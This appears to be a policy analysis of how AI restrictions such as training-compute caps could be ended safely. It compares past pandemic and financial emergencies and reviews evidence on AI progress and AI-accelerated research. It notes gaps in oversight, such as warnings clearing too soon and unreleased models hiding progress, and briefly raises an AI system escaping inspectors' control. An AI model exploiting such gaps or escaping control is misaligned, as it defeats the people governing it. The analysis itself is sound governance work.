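Capability depends roughly on computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training runs are capped at 10^24 operations and efficiency triples every year, then after five years a run at the cap achieves what would have taken 3^5, or 243, times as much computation (about 2.4 × 10^26 operations) with the methods in use when the cap began. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the multiple is about 7,800.

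Both rates are within the range of published estimates. Cunningham and colleagues list threefold a year for pretraining, the main stage of training, and between 3.5-fold and tenfold for all of AI development. Chan and colleagues use a doubling every 4.5 months, or slightly more than sixfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, whom both papers cite, found that pretraining progress is faster for larger runs, at about 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

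| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a capped run after five years | Years until it is worth 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 8 times | 11.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 98 times | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | 243 times | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 7,776 times | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | 100,000 times | 2.0 |

The last column shows how long companies would take to regain their earlier capability while obeying the treaty, if they had been training with 100 times the capped amount before it. With a threefold yearly gain, the government would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year to hold capability constant, which would bring it to about 4 × 10^21 operations after five years.

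These figures assume that research continues unhindered, but the cap itself may slow it. Companies could no longer test new methods in very large training runs, and some methods improve efficiency only at that scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a low cap would push efficiency gains towards the bottom of the range, and the hazard would grow much more slowly than in the 243-fold example.

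AI-driven AI research would have the opposite effect. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) considers a company whose training requirements used to halve every year. If AI systems tripled the pace of its software progress, those requirements would fall by a factor of eight in a year instead of two. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without more training computation. Companies would also get better at fine-tuning and at building tools around a model. They could apply those improvements to models trained before the cap, so some of the growth would not depend on new training runs.

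A ban on efficiency research would change the example more than a lower cap would. If everyone obeyed it, a run of 10^24 operations would be worth the same after five years as at the start, so the hazard would stop growing but would not shrink. Even a ban that stopped only nine tenths of the research could slow the hazard's growth considerably. If progress slowed in proportion, the yearly gain would fall from threefold to about 12%, and the capped run would be worth about 1.7 times as much after five years.

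A ban would be difficult to enforce because, as Davidson points out, advances in algorithms and data are hard to measure and control. Governments can count chips, but an idea for training a model more cheaply may exist only in a few people's heads or on one company's servers. Davidson also doubts that anyone can cleanly separate alignment work from other AI work, so a broad ban might stop some of the research meant to produce better safeguards, and so delay the ban's end.

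### The jump after a cap ends

When a government lifts a cap, companies can immediately use more computation and combine it with every efficiency gain they made under the cap. Suppose again that companies used 10^26 operations before the cap, that efficiency triples every year, and that the government lifts the cap after five years. Just before the cap is lifted, the best new model is equivalent to one trained with 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the original efficiency. If a company then returns to training runs of 10^26 operations, its next model has the equivalent of 2.4 × 10^28, a hundred times as much.

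Cunningham and colleagues use a relation in which each tenfold increase in computation goes with about 15 points on the Epoch index, so the company would gain about 30 points. That is nearly twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and it could come within the few months that a large training run takes. The jump would be larger if companies had kept buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the supply would grow nearly 400-fold in five years, which would add roughly another 39 points if training runs grew to match.

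The actual jump might be smaller. The relation comes from models that companies trained without a cap, and nobody would have tested five years of new methods at full size. The first large runs might fail or lack enough good data. If the cap also restricted the building of data centres, there would be less computation to release.

A cap would probably not leave companies with more capable systems than they would have had without it. But once it was lifted, years of progress could arrive in months, leaving little time to test safeguards on intermediate systems. Safeguards that worked for models under the cap might not work for one trained with a hundred times the computation, so a government that lifted the cap because those safeguards had matured would be relying on evidence about weaker systems.

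Finke proposes raising the limit in steps. A hundredfold increase takes about seven doublings, each worth between four and five points on the index by the same relation. Officials could check the safeguards after each step and stop raising the limit if the safeguards failed. A fixed end date would instead encourage a sudden jump. Finke notes that developers who are confident that an agreement will lapse can use the remaining time to prepare. They could install the chips and finish the training plans, then start the largest run they can afford on the day the cap ends.

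## How pandemic and financial emergencies were declared over

The first step of the argument about AI is partly the historical claim that governments lift emergency measures because the danger has passed. Officials usually gave reasons when they ended such measures, so it is possible to check whether the hazard had shrunk, the safeguards had been improved or inspected, or officials had come to see the threat differently.

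### The WHO's procedure

The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The declaration is closer to a warning than a control, because its recommendations are not binding. National governments decide whether to impose lockdowns and travel bans.

The International Health Regulations, a treaty, define an international public health emergency as an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. A committee of experts advises the WHO's Director-General, who makes the final decision on declaring or ending an emergency. The treaty long described how to end an emergency but gave no test for when it was over. Member states added one through the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments*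 (2024), which took effect in September 2025. Under this test, an emergency is over when the event no longer meets the definition.

An event can stop being extraordinary because it has gone away or because it has lasted long enough for people to get used to it. An AI law with the same wording would therefore have a natural end point, but a poor one, because officials could decide that very capable AI systems were no longer extraordinary even though they were as dangerous as before.

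The regulations also limit how long temporary recommendations can last. They lapse automatically after three months unless the Director-General renews them, and they may not continue past the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. Yet the WHO still had temporary recommendations in place in the fourth year of the COVID-19 emergency and the thirteenth year of the polio emergency. An expiry date in an AI law might be just as flexible.

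Measures can continue after an emergency ends. The Director-General can then issue new temporary recommendations to prevent the disease from returning or to detect it quickly. Standing recommendations, which are for long-term risks, do not require an emergency, according to a legal commentary in ASIL Insights (2024).

### COVID-19

The WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023. WHO (2023) cited falling deaths, fewer hospital and intensive care admissions, and high levels of immunity.

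A falling indicator was not enough by itself to end the Covid-19 emergency. When WHO declared it over, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said the pandemic had been on a downward trend for more than a year, as Gumbrecht, Howard and McPhillips report in *WHO says Covid-19 is no longer a global health emergency*. But in January 2023 he had still agreed with the committee that the emergency should continue, according to WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023). The committee wanted to keep the world's attention on the disease, as the vaccine alliance Gavi explains in *COVID-19 is no longer a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*.

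The WHO gave three causes for the lower risk. Most people had immunity from infection, vaccination or both, the variants in circulation did not seem to cause more severe illness, and doctors had become better at treating patients. Governments had administered 13.3 billion doses of vaccine, and 82% of adults over 60 had completed their first course. Immunity from infection is consistent with an epidemic running out of susceptible people, while vaccines and better treatment are safeguards. The WHO did not say how much each contributed, and probably nobody could have separated them precisely, since many people had been both infected and vaccinated.

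The WHO still rated the global risk from COVID-19 as high. Known deaths had averaged one every three minutes in the previous week, or about 480 a day, and Tedros said that the virus was "here to stay". One thing that had changed was the committee's view of the threat. It expected the virus to keep circulating and evolving, but no longer considered it "an unusual or unexpected event".

Verification had become worse. Tedros was concerned that countries were reporting much less surveillance data to the WHO, and he mentioned growing pandemic fatigue. In new recommendations, he asked governments to continue vaccination and surveillance and to keep lifting travel restrictions. Most controls had ended before the warning did, and Tedros said most countries had already returned to life as it was before the pandemic.

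### England's four tests

The British government published a plan for ending England's lockdown on 22 February 2021. It would lift restrictions in four steps, and before each step ministers had to be satisfied on four points:

- the vaccination programme was continuing successfully
- vaccines were sufficiently effective at preventing hospital admissions and deaths among vaccinated people
- infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that would put unsustainable pressure on the health service
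- new variants had not fundamentally changed the assessment of the risks

Two of these tests concern a safeguard, and the variant test concerns the assessment of the threat. Only the test on hospital pressure depends directly on the number of infections, and it can be met without that number falling, as long as hospitals could cope.

The steps had to be at least five weeks apart. Four weeks gave the effects of the previous step time to appear in the data, and the fifth gave people and businesses notice of the next one. The government could not tell from low case numbers during the lockdown whether it was safe to end it, but it could lift a few restrictions, wait, and observe what happened without them.

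The last step was due on 21 June at the earliest. A week before, the government postponed it for four weeks because of the Delta variant, which spread faster than earlier variants. It used the time to give more people a second dose, and lifted most of the remaining restrictions on 19 July, although infections were rising. The United Kingdom reported about 10,000 new cases on the day the plan appeared and about 40,000 on the day the restrictions ended. Over the same period, deaths fell from more than 400 a day to around 40. Ministers could let infections rise because vaccines had made each infection much less likely to kill.

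This is the clearest case here of a government lifting controls because it had a safeguard, even though the hazard was growing. An AI company could cite it as a precedent for ending a halt while capabilities continue to improve, if the safeguards are good enough. The comparison holds only if there is a measure of AI safeguards like the count of deaths, from which everyone could see within weeks whether the vaccines were working.

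The four tests set no numerical thresholds for how effective the vaccines had to be or how many hospital admissions would be unsustainable. The ministers who wanted to reopen the country also decided whether the tests had been met. They did delay the last step, so the tests were more than a formality. The government brought some restrictions back in December 2021, when the Omicron variant arrived, and removed them the following month.

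### Ebola and the 42 days

The rule for declaring an Ebola outbreak over is much more exact. A country has to go 42 days without a new case. WHO (2014) explained, when Nigeria reached that point, that this is twice the longest time between infection and symptoms, which is 21 days for Ebola. Anyone infected by the last known patient would fall ill within the first 21 days. The second 21 days allow for a case that health workers missed, because anyone that patient infected should also have fallen ill by the end.

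A WHO subcommittee sets the end date of an Ebola outbreak using epidemiological criteria, so the affected government does not decide alone. The WHO was also wary when case numbers fell but had not reached zero. In 2014 its experts saw cases in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone dip gradually and then flare up again several times.

Uganda's 2026 Ebola outbreak had 20 confirmed cases, including two deaths. According to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026), fifteen of the infections came from the neighbouring Democratic Republic of the Congo and five were caught locally. Health workers stopped the outbreak by finding and isolating the sick and tracing their contacts. Almost everyone in Uganda was still susceptible at the end, so the virus had not run short of people to infect. In the terms of the SIR model, health workers brought the infected share down to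 zero while the susceptible share stayed near 1.

Ebola receded completely in Uganda, but only because isolation removed it, so it was not self-limiting in the sense the argument requires. Anyone arguing that AI is different therefore has to show that no intervention could remove dangerous AI capabilities as thoroughly. It still seems likely that none could, because copies of a model are so hard to eliminate.

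Even this rule left some room for disagreement about when to start counting. Uganda's government first announced the end of the outbreak on 28 July, and allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) describes how the WHO defended it for doing so before the usual 42 days had passed. According to insider.gr's *ΠΟΥ* (2026), 42 days had passed by 28 July since the last case of local transmission, but the last imported patient had left hospital on 16 July. Counting 42 days from then gives 27 August, when the WHO declared the outbreak over.

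The rule also depends on surveillance, because a country that tests no one will find no cases. And an outbreak can start again after it has ended. Liberia was free of Ebola in May 2015, but the virus returned twice before the end of the year, according to WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016). Guinea began another 90 days of heightened surveillance as soon as it completed its 42 days, as the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *End of Ebola transmission in Guinea* (2015) reports.

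The WHO expected more flare-ups in West Africa when it ended the international Ebola emergency in March 2016. At the committee's meeting, the three countries presented their case numbers and their ability to detect and respond quickly to new clusters (Infection Control Today, 2016). The decision to end the emergency therefore relied partly on this safeguard, even though the hazard had almost disappeared.

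The 2026 epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was still far from meeting any such criterion in November. By 17 November, there had been 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Some areas had seen a slight decline, but WHO kept the international emergency in place. Uganda's experience with the same virus was very different, mainly because it detected nearly all its cases early.

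### Polio, an emergency without an end so far

The WHO declared the international spread of polio an emergency on 5 May 2014 and asked its committee to review the situation every three months. The emergency is still in force. The committee held its 45th meeting in May 2026, according to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, and the WHO extended its recommendations again from 21 August.

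Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports that by that time only four people had caught wild polio in 2026, three in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan. (The emergency also covers strains descended from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine, and these cause more cases.) The committee still agreed unanimously that the emergency should continue. It warned that falling case numbers did not prove the vaccination programme was good enough to eradicate the disease. Workers in Pakistan had found the virus in 57 environmental samples that year and could not reach about 250,000 children in one part of the country, mainly because of insecurity.

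WHO's polio emergency committee had good reason to distrust a low case count. The *Statement of the Thirtieth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2021) reported that wild polio had already "fallen to low levels", but three years later Afghanistan and Pakistan had 99 cases between them. Children are born without immunity, so the number of susceptible people grows again wherever vaccinators cannot go.

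The WHO treats four cases of wild polio as part of an emergency, but it stopped treating COVID-19 as one while the disease was still killing hundreds of people a day. These decisions follow from governments' aims rather than from case numbers. Governments want to eradicate polio, so any remaining transmission counts as a failure. They had given up on eradicating COVID-19 and wanted to make it manageable. A government that restricts AI research would face a similar choice. If it wants no dangerous capability to exist anywhere, its controls could last as long as the polio emergency or longer.

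### The bank holiday of 1933

Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States on 6 March 1933, two days after he took office. On 9 March, Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, which allowed the government to reopen banks it considered sound. The first banks reopened on 13 March in the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, and others followed over the next two days.

A bank needed a licence to reopen. In *A Monetary History of the United States*, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz count nearly 17,800 commercial banks before the holiday. Fewer than 12,000 of them had received a licence by the time the holiday ended. More than 5,000 stayed closed, and over 2,000 of these never reopened.

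In principle, banks reopened only after officials had verified that they were sound. The run had stopped because the banks were shut, so the government could not use the absence of queues to predict what would happen when they opened, and relied instead on an official judgement about each bank. But examiners could not inspect thousands of banks in a week and had to use whatever earlier reports they had. Some decisions were close to guesswork. Raymond Moley, an adviser to Roosevelt, later recalled that the head of the Federal Reserve in San Francisco doubted that Bank of America was solvent. When the Treasury Secretary asked whether he would take responsibility for keeping it closed, he said he would not, and the bank got its licence.

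The reopening succeeded anyway. Customers queued to bring money back, and within two weeks they had returned more than half the cash they had hoarded. The economist William Silber credits the new act more than the inspections, because the act allowed the Federal Reserve to supply reopened banks with practically unlimited currency. In his view, this amounted to a guarantee of all their deposits.

This precedent is less encouraging for AI than it first appears. A bank run depends on what depositors expect, so an official announcement that a bank is safe can help make it safe. The announcement could have worked even if the inspection behind it was poor. A licence does not make an AI system safer in this way. If the inspectors are wrong about whether the system can escape their control, public confidence in their judgement makes matters worse.

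Roosevelt's other measures lasted much longer than the bank holiday. His proclamation of 6 March also stopped banks from paying out gold, and in April he ordered people to hand in most of the gold they owned. Americans could not freely own it again until 31 December 1974. A Senate committee pointed out in 1973 that the country had legally been in a state of national emergency since March 1933. Congress ended the powers that depended on such old emergencies in September 1978, more than 45 years after the banks reopened.

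### The stress tests of 2009

In early 2009, investors doubted that the largest American banks could survive a deeper recession. Many banks had accepted government capital, which came with restrictions on pay and dividends. The Federal Reserve and other regulators then examined the 19 largest firms, which held about two thirds of the assets of the country's bank holding companies.

The regulators gave each firm the same two economic scenarios, one in line with forecasts at the time and one worse. They estimated each firm's losses and income over 2009 and 2010 and calculated how much capital it would have left. Even in the worse scenario, a firm needed to finish 2010 with core capital of at least 6% of its assets and common shareholders' capital of at least 4%, with riskier assets counting for more in both calculations. Any firm that fell short had to raise the difference.

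On 7 May, the regulators published the results for each firm. The 19 firms could lose about $600 billion in the worse scenario. Ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America. They had six months to raise it, and the Treasury promised to provide whatever they could not raise privately. Nine of the ten managed without further government capital.

The following month, the Treasury allowed ten large banks to repay $68 billion, which freed them from the restrictions. To repay, banks that had taken the test also had to show that they could sell shares to investors and borrow long-term without a government guarantee. The exit criterion was thus a safeguard, enough capital, verified by both regulators and the market.

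The crisis was not over by ordinary measures. Unemployment rose until October 2009, and 140 American banks failed that year, followed by another 157 in 2010. Regulators let the large banks leave government support because they thought those banks could withstand the hazard, without waiting for it to shrink.

A stress test's value depends on its scenario, though, and the worse scenario underestimated unemployment. It assumed an average rate of 8.9% in 2009, but the actual rate was 9.3%. The banks survived anyway, perhaps because their losses were smaller than the regulators had assumed for that level of unemployment, or because they expected the government to rescue them.

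European regulators ran a similar test on 91 banks in July 2010, with a worse outcome. They found that only seven needed more capital, €3.5 billion in all. Ireland's two largest banks both passed. Four months later, Ireland asked for an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks. The test seems to have been too lenient, as investors suspected at the time. A government that made passing a safety test the condition for lifting AI controls could end up with a reliable test or a lenient one. If the test was too lenient, the government might find out later than Ireland did, because investors can compare a bank test with prices and loan losses, and there is less outside information to check an AI test against.

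### The Federal Reserve's lending facilities

During the crisis, the Federal Reserve also lent to firms and markets that it does not normally lend to. It bought commercial paper, the short-term debt companies use to pay their bills, and lent to securities dealers and money market funds. It closed these programs on 1 February 2010, explaining that financial markets were working better.

This exit comes closest to the pattern in the argument, because the Federal Reserve watched the hazard recede and then ended the measure. It had also designed most of the facilities so that firms would leave on their own. For instance, it charged more for buying commercial paper than companies pay in a calm market. Companies needed the facility while private lenders were frightened, but had a cheaper alternative once those lenders returned. The Federal Reserve's holdings of commercial paper reached about $350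 billion in January 2009 and had fallen to less than a tenth of that by the time the facility closed. This decline was a good sign that firms no longer needed the facility.

An AI control could hardly work this way. A company borrows from the central bank because it is in trouble, and stops when the trouble passes. But it would want a legally required cap on training computation lifted from the first day, so that wish would not be evidence that lifting the cap was safe.

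The Federal Reserve also ended its swap lines, through which foreign central banks had obtained dollars to lend to their own banks, on 1 February 2010, but it reopened several of them in May because of the debt crisis in Europe. In 2013 it made the arrangements with five other central banks permanent. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it revived the facilities for commercial paper and securities dealers. The emergency of 2008 had ended, but banks and companies still relied on short-term funding that could vanish, which was the weakness behind that emergency.

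### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee investors the payments on them. In September 2008, when mortgage losses threatened both companies, their regulator took control of them under an arrangement called conservatorship. The Treasury eventually gave them about $190 billion.

At the outset, the regulator said the conservatorship would end when its director decided that the plan to restore the companies to a safe and solvent condition had succeeded. The regulator set no date or required amount of capital, and the director also controlled the companies.

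Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have been profitable since 2012, apart from occasional quarterly losses, and had paid the Treasury about $300 billion in dividends by 2019. House prices had recovered too. Yet at the end of 2025, more than 17 years after the government took them over, both companies were still in conservatorship.

One reason is that for several years the companies had to hand nearly all their profits to the Treasury, so they could not build up the capital to stand alone. The Treasury and the regulator did not agree on minimum conditions for their release until January 2021. The companies must have common shareholders' capital of at least 3% of assets, and the major lawsuits about the conservatorship must be over. Another reason is that investors buy the companies' securities because they believe the government backs them. If the government withdrew that backing without a replacement,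 mortgages might become more expensive, and Congress has never agreed on what the replacement should be.

The conservatorship shows that controls can outlast the danger that prompted them. The companies' losses ended long ago, but government control changed the companies and the market around them, and ending it became a separate problem. Restrictions on AI research might also outlast the danger they address. A government that took charge of the largest training runs, for instance, could come to depend on the systems it controlled and be reluctant to give up that control.

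### Where AI differs

On this record, the first step of the argument is too simple, because none of these emergencies ended without intervention. Uganda's Ebola measures and the Federal Reserve's lending facilities are the best examples of measures that ended because a hazard had receded, but in both cases it had receded in large part because of intervention. England relied on vaccines, and regulators in 2009 relied on bank capital and tests. The argument treats grounds of this kind as specific to AI. It would be more accurate to say that AI controls would have to rely on them entirely, while past emergency measures relied on them partly.

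The official reasons may also make officials look better than they deserve. Lockdowns were expensive and unpopular, members of the governing party were pressing for England to reopen, and banks wanted to escape the limits on pay. Even where a document cites vaccines or capital as the reason, ministers or regulators might not have waited for them indefinitely. If cost and impatience mattered more than officials admitted, AI controls could end for the same reasons before any safeguard was ready.

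The hazards in pandemics and financial crises could fall. Infections in Uganda reached zero, and in 1933 depositors returned their money to the banks. AI capability does not fall when companies stop their research.

This also makes it harder to correct the mistake of ending emergency measures too early. When Omicron arrived, the British government could bring back some restrictions, and the number of infected people could fall again within weeks. The Federal Reserve could reopen its swap lines in May after closing them in February. A government that lifted an AI control too early could also reimpose it, but by then companies might have trained more capable systems, which the control would then have to deal with.

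## What measurements of AI progress show

The second step of the argument is that AI capabilities persist and help produce further capabilities. Most charts of AI progress plot the best score so far, which cannot go down, so the absence of declines in these charts does not show that capabilities persist.

### Records of the level

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, so Epoch can estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia, a website that charts data on AI, explains. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

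According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on software tasks and runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

| Model | Date | Epoch index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 3.5 minutes |
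| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | – | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 | – |

A chart of record scores cannot show a decline in AI capability, and would look the same even if every AI company deleted its models. Concorde set the airliner record from New York to London in 1996, at under three hours, and the record still stands although nobody has been able to buy such a flight since 2003. Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 a score of 121.9, four points below the March version. The difference is within the margin of error, but even a certain decline would not have lowered the record. To detect a fall in capability, someone would have to keep testing the systems currently available.

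(The record can move down on paper. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, and GPT-4's score for March 2023 has been 125.8 in one edition, 126.2 in another and 122 in Globaia's November copy. GPT-4 itself did not change.)

METR's test has also nearly run out of hard tasks. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its estimate of 12 hours had a range from 5 to 66. If task length doubles every 129 days, the two ends of that range are about 16 months of progress apart. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so the test might not show a fall from 40 hours to 20 in the best available system.

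Public scores leave out models that companies have not released. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026. If companies held back their releases, public scores would stop rising while their internal models kept improving, and officials might wrongly conclude that progress had stalled.

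### Measures of the pace

Anthropic publishes a fairly direct measure of how much AI systems contribute to AI research. It divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and each month it rates how much of each task Claude did. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request and a person approves the result. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026. Globaia gives the shares for March to August as 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. No part of the work was fully automated.

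Claude also makes the ratings. Anthropic found that they matched its staff's ratings exactly 59% of the time and to within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the levels seem rather vague.

This share can fall for reasons unrelated to capability. If Anthropic told its researchers to direct every experiment themselves, the share could drop within a month even though Claude would be as capable as before.

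For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for about 11 weeks, interviewed researchers and saw scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, 1.9 times as fast.

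METR was confident that the growth of training compute had not sped up enough to cause this. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. This is better evidence that capabilities help to produce capabilities than researchers' reports of their own productivity, because it starts from the models they produced. (METR also saw informal polls in which staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, and treated them as very weak evidence.)

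The estimate could still be well off. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR itself warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 if METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

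Part of the difference between 1.9 and 1.4 may come from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. In Epoch's table, Anthropic's best model was three points behind the record at the end of September 2025, and in June 2026 the company set the record. Over that period its best score rose by 15.6 points and the record by 12.5, so about a fifth of the company's gain only closed the gap. Another possible explanation, according to METR, is that other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

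Epoch AI found that the record across the whole field had risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. The latest release makes it less certain that the pace is steady. The record rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but by about 19 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that benchmarks are a good guide to the pace of AI progress. He looked at figures from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI systems, which is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of tasks that systems could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. On this evidence, the pace has not kept increasing. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which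 has not published comparable figures, so he and METR could both be right, since they describe different companies and different kinds of work.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looks only at public models could see one jump with the Mythos models and otherwise no change of pace. The newest unreleased models raise the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A government that wanted an early warning would therefore need the companies' internal scores.

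### A warning that can clear too soon

Anthropic's safety policy contains its own acceleration warning, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions. The company must observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year. It measures this against both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

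The company's statements about this test changed within a few months. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than twofold. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, but in a system card (a report that accompanies a new model) that month, the company still judged that it had not met the test. On 10 November, it announced in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the test, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, the company had concluded that this model did not meet the test.

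Outside checks also came late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted report, but that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. An official required to issue a warning at exactly 2 could hardly have relied on such a measurement.

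Suppose, though, that a government could measure the pace precisely and used the same twofold test. Ordinary progress is 15 points a year on the index, so a warning applies when the pace reaches 30. The best model scores 174 when the warning begins and 204 after a year at that pace. If the pace then returns to 15, the warning clears, and the best model reaches 219 by the end of the second year. That is 45 points higher than when the warning began, nearly the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Even if progress stopped completely after the first year, the best model would still score 204 when the warning cleared.

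The choice of baseline could make this worse. If the government compared each year with the one before, the warning would end after twelve months at a steady 30 points a year, because the pace would have stopped rising. Anthropic's baseline avoids this problem because it is the pace without much help from AI, which does not rise when AI speeds the work up. But a warning based on expectations can also end because the company revises its forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so outsiders could not easily judge such a revision.

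METR's data do not yet show whether the pace of AI progress doubled once or will keep rising. Globaia reports that, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, 2027 will bring roughly two years' worth of progress at the earlier pace if the present pace holds. If each gain speeds up the next, the group's model puts the figure at four to five years. In the first case, a warning about acceleration could end early in 2027 even though progress would still be twice as fast as before.

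### Copies that nobody can recall

The models themselves provide better evidence for persistence. Training a model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the weights. Edwards and Emberson estimated in May 2026 that these open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months.

Epoch's table shows roughly the same lag. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 when it came out in July 2026, a little over four months after GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to pass that score. By the same method, the lag was about one month for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and nearly seven months for Kimi K2 Thinking that November. It may be longer in practical work than on benchmarks if open-weight developers tune their models to the tests.

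Once people in many countries have downloaded a model's weights, no developer or government can get every copy back. The developer can change the licence or take down the official download, but existing copies still work. Those copies have no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot switch them off or add a safeguard later.

If the leading companies halted their research and open-weight developers did not, the best score might stay the same for months while roughly the same capability spread from a few companies to anyone who could buy or rent the hardware. The hazard could therefore grow even after a control stopped the best models from improving, and an index of the best model would not show it.

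### If progress stalls

Anthropic considered three scenarios in *When AI builds itself*. AI capabilities may stall near their present level. AI systems may keep making research more efficient while people direct it. Or they may take over the research completely and design their own successors.

Even if AI progress stalled, which would be the most favourable case for the warning to end by itself, Anthropic expected today's capabilities to keep spreading through the world. If open-weight developers' lag of about four months held, they would match the closed models within the year, unless they stalled for the same reason as the leading companies. More people could then use the capability for harm, though more defenders could use it too.

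In the other two scenarios, progress might also slow eventually, but at a higher level of capability. The three scenarios differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but the stock does not shrink in any of them.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computation, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. A stall remains possible, and would be the more likely outcome if Naam's data from OpenAI are typical of research as a whole.

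### How a capability could be lost

Companies run their most capable systems on servers they control or rent, and can withdraw access within hours. A government could order them to do so. This might help a great deal in an emergency, but the company would still have the weights and could restore access just as quickly. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Withdrawing access can help control a hazard, but it is weaker evidence that the hazard has ended, and it has no effect on weights that other people have already downloaded.

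AI chips wear out, and if a tenth of the world's supply failed every year and nobody made new ones, about 12% would be left after 20 years. That would matter for any danger that depends on running very many copies of a model at once. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents running at once in August on its most-used internal platform alone. But a single copy of a model needs only a tiny share of the world's chips, and losing this many chips would require production to stop everywhere for decades. A ban on AI research would not by itself stop production, because people want chips for many other purposes.

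The loss of know-how is a more serious objection. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that designing a nuclear weapon takes not only written information but also judgement that designers acquire by practice and pass on in person. Soviet scientists, for instance, had detailed descriptions of the American bomb from spies and still needed about four years to test their own. If all design work stopped for long enough, the last experienced designers would die without successors, and nuclear weapons would to some extent be uninvented. A later government that wanted them would have to rediscover much of the craft.

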